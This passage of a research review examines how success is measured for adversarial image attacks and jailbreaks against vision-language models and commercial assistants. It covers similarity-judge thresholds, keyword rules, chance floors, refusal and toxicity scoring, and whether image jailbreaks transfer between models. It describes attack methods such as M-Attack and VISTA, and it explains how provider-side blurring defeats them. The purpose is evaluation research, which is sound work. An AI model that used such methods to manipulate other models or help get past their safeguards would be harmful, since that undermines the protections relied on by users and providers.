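A changed verdict may also come with an explanation that reveals the forgery. Qian had GPT-4 rate how well the explanation supported the new verdict, on a scale of 1 to 5, in up to 500 sampled cases. Plain PGD changed the verdict in 364 cases, but only 14.6% of those explanations scored 4 or more. If success required both a wrong verdict and a supporting explanation, PGD's success rate would fall from 73% to about 11%, while the full JECA² attack's would fall from 87% to 76%. JECA² had an advantage because it could also alter the prompt, and no human checked GPT-4's ratings.

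## Transfer attacks on commercial assistants scored by similarity

The companies that make the main commercial assistants don't release the weights, so researchers usually test these systems with transfer attacks. They alter a picture until open image encoders represent it much like a second picture, the target. They then ask the assistant to describe the altered picture, aiming for a description that fits the target. No assistant will reproduce a target caption word for word, so researchers measure how similar the description is to the caption and set a threshold for success. The choice of threshold can change the success rate of a single attack by tens of percentage points.

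### From text embeddings to judge models

In 2023 Yunqing Zhao and colleagues introduced AttackVLM, an early transfer attack on vision-language models. They used CLIP's text encoders to measure the cosine similarity between the model's answer and the target text. They reported average similarities without setting a threshold for success, so, as with CIDEr, readers can't tell how many attacks succeeded.

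In the same year, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues attacked Bard, then Google's assistant. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack succeeded on 22% of pictures and that Bard rejected another 5%. The 22% is an untargeted rate, because an attack counted as a success if Bard got the main object in the picture wrong. Li and colleagues object that studies using "main object" criteria never clearly defined the term, which left room for scorers' bias. When they tried the same attack method on GPT-4o with a chosen target and a judge model, it succeeded on 9% of pictures.

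### How the current procedure works

Judge models have since replaced both kinds of scoring in most studies of this type. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The assistant receives the altered picture with the prompt "Describe this image."
2. The same assistant describes the unaltered target picture.
3. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, reads the two descriptions and rates their similarity from 0 to 1.
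4. The attack counts as a success if the rating reaches a threshold.

The judge's instructions explain the scale roughly as follows:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | Same subject, with closely related or nearly identical descriptions |
| 0.7–0.8 | Same subject and core meaning, though some details differ |
| 0.5–0.7 | Same subject from a different perspective, or with details missing |
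| 0.3–0.5 | Same general theme, but different descriptions |
| 0.0–0.2 | Different subjects |

The judge is also instructed to ignore fine details and to give a high rating if one description adds information without contradicting the other. A threshold of 0.3 is therefore close to the "same topic" criterion for targeted attacks, and 0.7 to "same meaning". If the target shows a cat asleep on a sofa, "A pet resting indoors" might pass at 0.3 but should fail at 0.7.

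The judge receives neither picture, nor any description of the original, so a description that mentions both the cat and the original golden retriever can still score well. The reference text also comes from the assistant under test. This should cancel out some differences in style between assistants, but if an assistant describes everything in similar terms, even unrelated pictures will appear to match.

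Let $s_i$ be the rating for picture $i$ out of $n$, and $\tau$ the threshold. The attack success rate (ASR) is then a function of the threshold:

$$\text{ASR}(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]$$

Many studies also report the average rating, which equals the area under this curve:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i=\int_0^1\text{ASR}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The average avoids the choice of a threshold but, like average CIDEr, doesn't determine the success rate.

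### M-Attack and the keyword rule

Li and colleagues introduced M-Attack in March 2025. The attack alters an image over 300 steps. At each step, it takes a random crop of the image and moves the crop's representation closer to the target's in three CLIP encoders. The main test used 100 photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a similarity threshold of 0.3.

The researchers also scored the attack by keywords. People labelled each target picture with several words, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o then checked the assistant's description for each keyword or a phrase with a similar meaning, and the researchers reviewed a fifth of its output by hand. The table compares the success rate from the judge with the rates from three versions of the keyword rule.

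| Assistant | Judge, threshold 0.3 | At least one keyword | Over half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |

The paper's subtitle gives a success rate of over 90%, but on GPT-4o this holds only under the judge's lenient threshold. The judge passed at least 13 of the 100 attacks even though the assistant's responses contained none of the keywords. The strictest rule, which requires every keyword, is probably too strict, since a description can capture a scene and still omit one. Testers could find the ceiling for this rule by applying it to the assistant's descriptions of the target pictures. If those contained every keyword only half the time, the attack's 13% success rate under this rule would look better.

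The budget matters too, and its effect depends on the assistant and the criterion.

| Budget | GPT-4o, judge | GPT-4o, all keywords | Gemini 2.0, judge | Claude 3.5, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 3% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 12% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 13% | 78% | 29% |

Doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the judged rate on GPT-4o by 13 points but the all-keywords rate by only one, so most of the added successes seem to be looser matches. On Claude 3.5, the same doubling raised the judged rate almost sixfold, so a study limited to 8/255 would have found that assistant nearly immune.

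Labelling keywords for 1,000 pictures would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues varied the judge's threshold instead. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5, 39.9% at 0.7 and 5.6% at 0.9. The 86.8% is lower than the 95% measured on the original 100 pictures, and slightly below the lower bound of that result's 95% Wilson interval (88.8%). Those 100 pictures may have been easier than average.

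For both attacks and all three assistants, the success rates at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 were identical, as were those at 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge apparently used only a handful of values. Li and colleagues require a rating above 0.3, while some later researchers also accept exactly 0.3. If a judge often gives round numbers, these two rules could produce noticeably different success rates.

The other attack in this comparison was AnyAttack, which VisInject later used for its second stage. Its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 41.9% at a threshold of 0.3 to 8.2% at 0.4, so about four fifths of its successes at 0.3 were only loosely related to the target. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack led M-Attack by 21.1% to 19.4% at 0.3 but trailed it at every higher threshold. The gap at 0.3 is small enough to be due to chance, but results at that threshold alone could not have shown that M-Attack was the better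 method on Claude.

A low targeted success rate can also understate an attack's effect on the model's answers. For three earlier attacks, Li and colleagues counted the failures that produced vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". These made up 6% to 21% of failures on GPT-4o and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0. Some of these descriptions would count as successes under an untargeted criterion.

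### One attack at four thresholds

Yuan, Mao and colleagues reran M-Attack for *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (May 2026). They used 1,000 pairs of source and target pictures, a budget of 16/255 and GPT-4o as the judge. Their main threshold was 0.5, and an appendix gives results at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows M-Attack's success rate on eight of the 15 models they tested.

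| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 23.4% | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5% | 49.2% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 42.1% | 25.9% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.6% | 42.9% | 24.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 26.8% | 13.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.1% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.0% | 18.9% | 14.6% | 7.7% |

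Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 more than doubles the success rate on GPT-5.2 and adds 31 points on Claude Opus 4.6. At 0.9, where the two descriptions must mean nearly the same thing, M-Attack hardly ever succeeds on a commercial assistant. The attack reliably moves a description towards the right subject but seldom reproduces the whole scene.

Yuan and colleagues reply that the attack methods rank in the same order at all four thresholds. Their own method, FRA-Attack, usually comes first, followed by M-Attack-V2, FOA-Attack and M-Attack. The order of these four stays the same across thresholds on 12 of the 15 models and changes on the other three. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, FRA-Attack leads M-Attack-V2 by 67.4% to 65.9% at a threshold of 0.5 but trails it by 45.5% to 48.6% at 0.7. The leader also changes on Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, and the two weakest of the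 four swap places on Llama 3.2. None of the reversed gaps is larger than about three points, and the researchers say that rates can vary randomly by two or three points between runs.

Yuan and colleagues also ran M-Attack-V2 without one of its standard features, which collects several pictures similar to the target. They removed it to give every method a single target, so the comparison doesn't cover the released version of M-Attack-V2.

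Even when attacks rank in the same order at every threshold, the size of the improvement can depend on the threshold. On GPT-5.4, FRA-Attack succeeds 1.4 times as often as M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3, 1.9 times as often at 0.5 and 2.6 times as often at 0.7. Authors therefore have a reason to prefer a strict threshold if they want to show a large improvement, or a lenient one if they want to report a high success rate.

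The order of the models is less stable than the order of the attacks. At 0.3, M-Attack's success rate is almost 16 points higher on Gemini 3 Flash than on GPT-5.2, but at 0.7 the rates differ by 0.3 points. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error can't explain the larger gap. Perhaps many of Gemini 3 Flash's descriptions shared a theme with the target without naming the same subject.

The rank of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, changes the most with the threshold. Among the 12 models that ran without extra reasoning, it has the seventh-highest success rate at 0.3, the lowest at 0.5 and the highest at 0.9. It would look like the most robust of the 12 if only the results at 0.5 were reported. Its average rating of 0.318 is almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash's 0.310, although their success rates at 0.5 differ by eight points.

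### Chance floors

Some descriptions will resemble the target even if the attack has no effect. For example, two unrelated photographs may both show people outdoors, and the judge may rate the similarity of their descriptions at 0.3. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often this happens.

Yuan and colleagues also ran four weaker attacks, including AttackVLM and AnyAttack, on the first 100 pairs, which gives a rough estimate of the success rate to expect without an effective attack. At a threshold of 0.3, these attacks succeeded 0% to 9% of the time, mostly 3% to 8%, on the six commercial assistants without extra reasoning. At 0.5, they succeeded at most 1% of the time. M-Attack's 24.0% success rate on GPT-5.2 at 0.5 is therefore almost entirely an effect of the attack.

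On Gemma-3-27B, the same four attacks succeeded 54% to 68% of the time at a similarity threshold of 0.3, 9% to 16% at 0.5, and 4% to 10% at 0.9. M-Attack's 72.0% at 0.3 is just above this range. At 0.9, AttackVLM scored 10%, more than M-Attack's 7.7%. So Gemma's first place at the strictest threshold probably has little to do with M-Attack.

The correction for judge error gives a sense of how much this matters. With the floor $f$ as the false positive rate, and assuming that the judge misses no real successes, a measured rate $r$ becomes

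$$\frac{r-f}{1-f}$$

At a similarity threshold of 0.3, the four weak attacks had an average success rate of 61% on Gemma. With that average as the floor, M-Attack's 72.0% becomes (0.72 − 0.61)/0.39, or about 28%. On GPT-5.2 the average floor was about 7%, so M-Attack's 51.6% becomes about 48%. The correction changes which model looks more vulnerable, from Gemma by 20 points to GPT-5.2 by about the same margin. Gemma's corrected figure is very uncertain, because it would be 39% with the lowest of the four floors and 12.5% with the highest.

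Yuan and colleagues don't explain Gemma's results. Descriptions of unrelated pictures should almost never get a rating of 0.9, so one possible cause is that Gemma gave stock answers. If it failed to process some pictures and replied to each with the same apology, the judge would correctly rate those replies as nearly identical. Reading the highly rated descriptions would quickly show whether this happened.

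The high floor doesn't seem to be a general property of Gemma models. In September 2026, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues) used the same kind of scoring on 24 models, with a threshold of 0.5. On the model listed as Gemma 3, the two weakest attacks succeeded 0.3% and 1.1% of the time. One of them, AnyAttack, had scored 9% on Gemma-3-27B in the earlier study. The two tests may have used different Gemma models or different settings, so every new experiment needs its own floor measurement.

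Weak attacks measure the floor imperfectly because they may sometimes work. A better control would compare the assistant's description of each unaltered source picture with its description of the target. This requires only one more answer per picture, since the tester already has the target descriptions. Testers can also rate each description against a randomly chosen wrong target, much as Schlarmann and Hein shuffled captions to find the floor for CIDEr.

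Keyword rules also record some successes when an attack fails. In the 2025 tests, AttackVLM succeeded on at most 2% of pictures according to the judge, but 7% to 9% of GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least one of the target's keywords. Common words such as "man" or "tree" could easily produce such matches.

### What people accept as a match

Floors show how often a threshold accepts unrelated descriptions, but choosing a threshold also requires knowing which descriptions people would accept. In October 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* compared a judge's decisions with people's. The paper's attack, VISTA, covers parts of a picture, records how a model's answers change, and uses those changes to decide where to alter the picture. VISTA-Victim records the answers of the assistant under attack, using 121 queries per picture. VISTA-Proxy records an open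 model's answers instead and doesn't query the assistant until the final test.

They used 100 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255. These are VISTA-Victim's success rates at four thresholds:

| Assistant | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

At a similarity threshold of 0.3, VISTA's success rate is 12 points higher against GPT-5 than against Gemini 3.5 Flash, but at 0.8 it is no higher. The rate against Claude falls fastest, from 70% at 0.3 to 11% at 0.7, so the same ratings can show VISTA fooling Claude most of the time or only rarely, depending on the threshold.

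To compare the judge with people, three annotators read 300 descriptions that the assistants had written of VISTA-Proxy's pictures. They decided by majority vote whether each description matched the target's meaning, without knowing the judge's decision. The annotators accepted 77.7% of the descriptions, and the judge accepted 79.3% at a threshold of 0.3. The judge agreed with the majority on 93.7% of the descriptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which is much better evidence that it matches human judgment than the similar totals alone.

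The published totals are enough to work out how often the judge made each kind of error. The judge accepted 238 descriptions, the annotators accepted 233, and they disagreed on 19, so the judge must have accepted 12 that people rejected and rejected seven that people accepted. It therefore accepted 97% of the descriptions that people counted as successes and 18% of the 67 that they counted as failures. The second rate is uncertain because there were so few failures. It may also be specific to strong attacks, whose failures are more likely to be near misses.

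This supports a threshold of 0.3 for VISTA, even though the judge's instructions describe ratings just above it as "related but not highly similar". If VISTA-Proxy's ratings fall off as quickly as VISTA-Victim's, a threshold of 0.5 would accept only about half of the descriptions, whereas the annotators accepted more than three quarters. But Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared the annotators' verdicts only with the 0.3 threshold. Annotators asked to decide whether the two descriptions could be of the same photograph might have agreed better with a threshold of 0.7.

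The human results and the chance floors are compatible, even though they seem to support different thresholds, because a judge's precision depends on how often the attack works. Ratings between 0.3 and 0.5 may mostly be real successes for a strong attack and coincidences for a weak one. Testers can avoid much of the problem by publishing the full distribution of ratings along with the chance floor.

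In the same study, the attacks rank differently when scored by keyword count instead of the judge's rating, even if their order barely changes with the judge's threshold. By the judge's rating, VISTA-Victim was slightly ahead of M-Attack on GPT-5 (97% to 96%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (85% to 81%), though both gaps are within sampling error. But M-Attack was well ahead in the share of descriptions with at least two of the target's three keywords, by 63% to 39% on GPT-5 and 55% to 29% on Gemini.

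The exact wording of the request for a description made little difference. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried four prompts on VISTA-Proxy's pictures, including one asking for detail and one asking for a concise answer. Success rates ranged from 90% to 93% on GPT-5, from 80% to 82% on Gemini and from 61% to 64% on Claude. All four prompts asked for a general description, though, and users often ask about something specific.

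Nie and colleagues asked six assistants specific questions about the original pictures. M-Attack lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 29.3%, and their own method, O-Attack, lowered it to 16.1%. The altered pictures clearly disrupt more than captions, but any wrong answer lowers accuracy, whether or not it fits the target. To extend the similarity results to questions, testers would have to ask the same question about the altered picture and the target, then compare the answers.

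### Testing a service that keeps changing

A success rate for a commercial assistant describes one version of it, reached through one interface on particular dates. Model names don't always identify the version. Nie and colleagues list one assistant as "Gemini 3.1" but cite documentation for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The newest assistants they tested are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models have come out since.

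Switching on extra reasoning has had little effect on attack success rates so far. In tests by Yuan and colleagues at a threshold of 0.5, it changed M-Attack's success rate from 23.4% to 23.0% on GPT-5.4, from 49.2% to 45.6% on Claude Opus 4.6, and not at all on Gemini 3 Flash. O-Attack's rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a high level of it, but this difference could be noise in a test of 100 pictures. Reasoning may have little effect because the assistant reasons in text after its image encoder has misread the picture.

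The provider's processing of uploaded pictures matters much more. Yuan and colleagues blurred 100 altered pictures very slightly before sending them to the assistants. FRA-Attack's success rate was then 3% on GPT-5.4 and 29% on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 44.5% and 76.8% in the main test without blurring. If a provider started blurring uploads this way, an old attack would appear to fail against a new model even if the model itself were no more robust. Attackers who knew about the blurring could probably design around it.

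Chat websites may also process pictures differently from the APIs that researchers normally use. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 of VISTA-Proxy's pictures by hand to the public websites of three assistants and report 92% success overall. This shows that the attack can survive normal use, but they don't say how they selected the pictures, so the rate is hard to compare with the 79.3% average in their main test. They name GPT-5 as one of the assistants in the text but label a printed example GPT-5.5.

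As in white-box tests, a low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. M-Attack succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash when Yuan and colleagues computed it on one CLIP encoder instead of three. In the later tests by Nie and colleagues, M-Attack succeeded on 29.1% of pictures with GPT-5.4 and O-Attack on 77.2%, at the same threshold and budget. On Seed 2.0, none of six earlier attacks exceeded 23.4%, but O-Attack reached 49.2%.

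Comparisons between model versions are most informative when one team tests both with the same pictures and judge. Yuan and colleagues found that M-Attack's success rate at a similarity threshold of 0.5 was 42.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26.8% on Gemini 3 Flash, which is reasonable evidence that the newer model resisted this attack better. Results from separate studies are much harder to combine. At a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 77% in Yuan and colleagues' study and 9% in the VISTA study.

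The judge is often a commercial service too, and its provider can update or withdraw it. Researchers can protect against this by storing every altered picture, both descriptions, the judge's rating and the date. A later team could then re-rate the old descriptions with a new judge and distinguish changes in the scoring from changes in the assistant.

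## Experiments that count harmful answers as success

Testers can check a description against the photograph, but they have no such reference in a jailbreak test, because the attacker wants the model to comply with a harmful request and it can do so in many ways. The correct answer is a refusal. The picture often has nothing to do with the request and serves only to make the model more likely to comply.

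Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house and attaches an altered picture. The table shows how four common scoring rules would probably treat six invented replies.

| Answer | No refusal phrase | Toxicity classifier | Yes-or-no judge | Graded usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | no | no | no | 0 |
| "Please talk to your neighbour instead." | success | no | no | 0 |
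| The word "door" repeated fifty times | success | no | no | 0 |
| Insults about the neighbour | success | success | no | 0 |
| A polite but vague outline | success | no | success | 0.1 |
| A polite and workable plan | success | no | success | 0.9 |
| **Overall** | **83%** | **17%** | **33%** | **0.17 on average** |

The toxicity classifier flags only the insults, which are no use to a burglar, and misses the workable plan.

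### From refusal phrases to graded usefulness

The simplest rule searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without one as a success. The attack success rate is then 100% minus the refusal rate. An altered image that only confuses the model can therefore get a high success rate, because incoherent answers rarely contain these phrases. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of plain requests, keyword matching gave twice the success rate of a stricter judge.

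Toxicity classifiers detect offensive language. Two common ones, Perspective API and Detoxify, score a text from 0 to 1 on six attributes such as profanity and threats, and researchers usually count a score above 0.5 as toxic. These classifiers suit prompts that invite abusive text, such as the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts, but they can miss dangerous instructions written in polite language.

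A judge model that reads both the request and the answer can decide whether the answer does what the user asked. Judge models make mistakes, and a yes-or-no verdict scores a vague outline the same as a workable plan.

Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a set of requests for specific harmful information and an automated evaluator that grades how useful each answer is. The evaluator's grades agreed with human judgements better than those of earlier methods, which substantially overstated how well jailbreaks worked. According to Souly and colleagues, much of the gap arises because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so it complies but gives a poor answer.

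Yes-or-no verdicts and grades can rank results differently. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, scored one attack both ways on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. The judge counted slightly more answers as successes from Qwen2-VL (72.7%) than from the older Qwen-VL-Chat (71.9%), but Qwen2-VL's answers were less useful on average, with a StrongREJECT grade of 0.45 compared with 0.55. Dividing the grade by the success rate gives the highest average grade the successful answers could have had, about 0.62 for Qwen2-VL and 0.76 for Qwen-VL-Chat.

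### One set of outputs, from 2% to 61%

Even when experiments score only toxicity, the result can depend on which attribute they use. In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) computed an altered picture on InstructBLIP with a budget of 16/255 and showed it to LLaVA along with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the share of LLaVA's answers that Perspective API flagged with the altered picture and with an unaltered one.

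| Attribute | Unaltered picture | Altered picture | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six | 9.2% | 60.7% | 51.5 |
| Toxicity | 5.5% | 53.6% | 48.1 |
| Profanity | 5.0% | 47.7% | 42.7 |
| Sexually explicit | 2.6% | 17.0% | 14.4 |
| Threat | 0.9% | 4.7% | 3.8 |
| Identity attack | 0% | 3.5% | 3.5 |
| Severe toxicity | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3 |

The same answers support a success rate of 60.7%, 53.6% or 2.3%. Much of the highest figure is swearing.

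LLaVA's low baseline makes its 60.7% more informative than similar figures for other models. With unaltered pictures, 34.2% of InstructBLIP's answers and 34.8% of MiniGPT-4's already had at least one toxic attribute. MiniGPT-4's rate rose to 46.6%, only about 12 points above its baseline, when Guan and colleagues gave it pictures computed on InstructBLIP at the same budget.

The LLaVA results are also strangely uniform. The "any attribute" rate stayed between 59.8% and 61.6% whether the picture was computed on InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 or LLaVA itself, and whether the budget was 16/255, 64/255 or unlimited. Attacks normally work better on the model they were computed on and with a larger budget. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance make LLaVA less restrained, or something else differed between the clean and attacked tests. Guan and colleagues list only 20.6% for an earlier attack transferred from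 InstructBLIP, which makes the first explanation less likely if the test conditions were the same. They report no control with random noise, so we can't tell from the baseline alone whether the optimisation caused the increase.

The same study used GPT-4o to judge answers to 40 harmful instructions. For pictures computed on LLaVA itself at 16/255, the success rate for requests about violence and crime rose from 15.4% to 62.5%, but the rate for requests about harming humanity went from 44.0% to 44.4%. Guan and colleagues repeated each prompt ten times. They say in one place that they averaged the results, and in another that they counted a success if any of the ten answers was harmful. The second rule can give a much higher rate, so these success rates are hard to interpret.

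### Separating refusals from failures to follow the request

A model that misunderstands a harmful request hasn't refused it, but it hasn't helped the attacker either. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Seeing the Threat*, gave such answers a category of their own, so that

$$P(\text{refusal})+P(\text{non-following})+P(\text{success})=1$$

In Ren and colleagues' scheme, a judge model first sorts the answers into these categories. It divides refusals into three types: hard refusals give nothing, soft refusals give only general background, and partial refusals fulfil part of the request and withhold the rest. The judge then grades from 1 to 5 how specifically and helpfully the answer fulfils the request, and the grade is rescaled to 0–1. It judges every answer three times, and the majority decides.

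The experiments covered four open models and four sets of harmful prompts with pictures. The last column shows the success rate if every answer outside the refusal categories were counted as a success.

| Model | Refusal, all types | Non-following | Success | Non-following plus success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 42% | 1% | 57% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 39% | 1% | 59% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36% | 15% | 48% | 63% |
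| Llama 3.2 Vision | 20% | 76% | 4% | 80% |

Llama 3.2 Vision has the lowest success rate, but it would have the highest if answers that don't follow the instruction also counted as successes. Counting them would change the other models' rates by 1 to 15 points.

The categories overlap more than the equation suggests. According to Ren and colleagues, many of Llama's non-following answers were generic refusals, in which the model wrongly treated the prompt as a request to identify someone. Their instructions tell the judge to choose non-following over refusal when both apply. Llama's true refusal rate is therefore probably well above 20%, and a search for refusal phrases might have caught many of these answers.

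Partial refusals matter too, since half an answer may be enough for an attacker. Counting them as successes raises LLaVA's attack success rate from 48% to 67% and moves it ahead of InternVL, at 65%. The second stage should help with such cases, but the published overall grades contain an error, since InternVL's is 1.43 on a scale that ends at 1. The grades for individual datasets are within range, from 0.76 to 0.90 for InternVL and from 0.49 to 0.70 for Llama, so the rare successful attacks on Llama also produced answers that were less useful to the attacker.

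Some of the prompts are questionable tests of safety. One asks for a remedy for high blood pressure, and it is hard to call LLaVA's advice about lifestyle changes a safety failure. Ren and colleagues found that success rates and grades fell when they removed requests for professional advice. Cui and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding the legal, financial and health topics from SafeBench, another set of harmful requests.

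### The Retention Score

All the rates so far depend on the attacks that researchers happened to try. Li, Chen and Ho, in *Retention Score*, propose a measure that requires no attack. For a picture $I$ and prompt $T$, let $M_{nt}(I,T)$ be the probability that a toxicity classifier assigns to the answer being non-toxic, and $M_t(I,T)=1-M_{nt}(I,T)$ the probability that it is toxic. An image generator produces $n$ variants $I_1,\dots,I_n$ of the picture, and the model answers $m$ prompts about each. The score for images is

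$$R=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\big\{M_{nt}(I_i,T_j)-M_t(I_i,T_j),\;0\big\}$$

An answer that is 90% likely to be non-toxic has a margin of 0.8 and contributes about 1.0. An answer at or below 50% contributes nothing, and the highest possible score is $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25.

The accompanying theorem uses the score, $R$, as a safe distance for prompts whose answers the classifier labels non-toxic before the picture is changed. As the number of variants goes to infinity, the probability of a non-toxic answer stays at or above 50% for every change with an ℓ2 norm below $R$. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

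This distance is tiny compared with the usual perturbation budget. Changing every colour value of a 224 × 224 image by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 24, nearly 20 times the highest possible score of 1.25. A norm of 1.25 spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by less than one brightness level. Li and colleagues compared their scores with the success of an attack at 16/255, which was far outside the range the theorem covers.

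Another reason for caution is that the theorem applies the average score to each prompt, even though a large margin on one prompt does not protect another. In practice, the number of variants is also finite. Even a perfect guarantee would cover only what the toxicity classifier detects, so politely worded instructions for making a weapon could count as safe.

There is some support for using the score to rank models. MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.24, and the attack succeeded on 42.5%, 50.0% and 58.4% of attempts, so it succeeded less often on models with higher scores. With three models, the rankings would match by chance one time in six. The pattern did not hold within LLaVA, where pictures of men had both the lowest score and the lowest attack success rate.

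Li and colleagues also scored commercial assistants, counting a blocked prompt as a non-toxic answer. Switching Gemini's safety filter from "none" to "few" raised the score from 0.25 to 1.19, so the score partly measures the filter. GPT-4V scored 1.21, between Gemini's "few" and "some" settings, although Li and colleagues place it between "some" and "most". All these scores except the 0.25 are within about 5% of the maximum, which leaves little room to tell well-defended systems apart.

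### Whether image jailbreaks transfer

Two studies from 2023 showed that altered images could jailbreak models when the attacker had the models' weights. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues computed gradients from the model's output back to the pixels and used them to alter images so that the model produced toxic text. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues optimised a single image using a small collection of derogatory sentences. The image also made the model comply with harmful requests on other subjects. Qi and colleagues saw more toxic answers from models they hadn't attacked, but didn't show that full jailbreaks transferred.

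In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on more than 40 open models. They did not limit how much each pixel could change, and they had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and helpful the answers were. Every image jailbroke the model it was computed on, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Images computed on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no models outside the group.

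Attacks transferred only between near-identical models. Three models differed from the attacked one only in having extra training data, and their ratings rose from about 15% of the maximum to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. Training one model for two more passes through its data removed most of the effect. Attacking eight close relatives of a target usually produced strong transfer, but attackers seldom have access to that many close relatives of a commercial assistant.

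An earlier study by Zhenxing Niu and colleagues reported successful transfer, and Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Niu and colleagues counted any answer as a success unless it began with a listed refusal phrase, and didn't report how often the models complied without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same LLaVA model one of the prompts printed in that study, without a picture, and got a nearly identical fake news story.

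Later work partly overturns the 2024 result. Cui and colleagues optimised one image on Qwen2-VL and tried it on other models. On SafeBench, its success rate averaged 71.1% across five models, compared with 40.6% without an attack. They also recomputed the image by Qi and colleagues on Qwen2-VL, but it reached only 41.5%, so the older method still failed to transfer.

The new attack also changes the wording of the request, so the effect of the wording needs its own baseline. The AdvBench results below separate this effect from that of the image.

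| Model | No attack | New wording, no image | New wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the wording accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. On the other three models, the image adds 28 to 62 points, which is good evidence of transfer. StrongREJECT grades also rose on all four models, so the successful answers weren't just nonsense. On three small commercial models, the average success rate for a set of milder requests rose modestly, from 20.0% to 32.3%, but Cui and colleagues don't separate the effect of the wording from that of the image in this test.

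### Goal, method or scoring

Transferable image jailbreaks are rare, but attacks that change how a model describes an image often work on commercial assistants. The evidence suggests that this difference is mainly due to the method.

Cui and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they changed the method but kept the same goal and judge. Their attack restricts the patterns that the image can contain and rewards answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. Removing the restrictions lowered the success rate on AdvBench from 35.8% to 2.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 30.0% to 9.4% on GLM-4.1V. This fits a conjecture by Schaeffer and colleagues that an unrestricted image gives the optimiser so much freedom that it can easily find an image that exploits quirks of a single model. They estimate that there are about 10 to the power of two million possible images of the size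 they used.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representations usually can't. In their mathematical example, two networks compute the same function, but the second stores its representations in a rotated form. Any change to the input affects both equally. The change that does the most damage when added to the first network's representation does $\cos\theta$ times as much damage when added to the second's, where $\theta$ depends on the rotation. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, $\cos\theta$ averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$, or about 1.6% when $H$ is 4,096.

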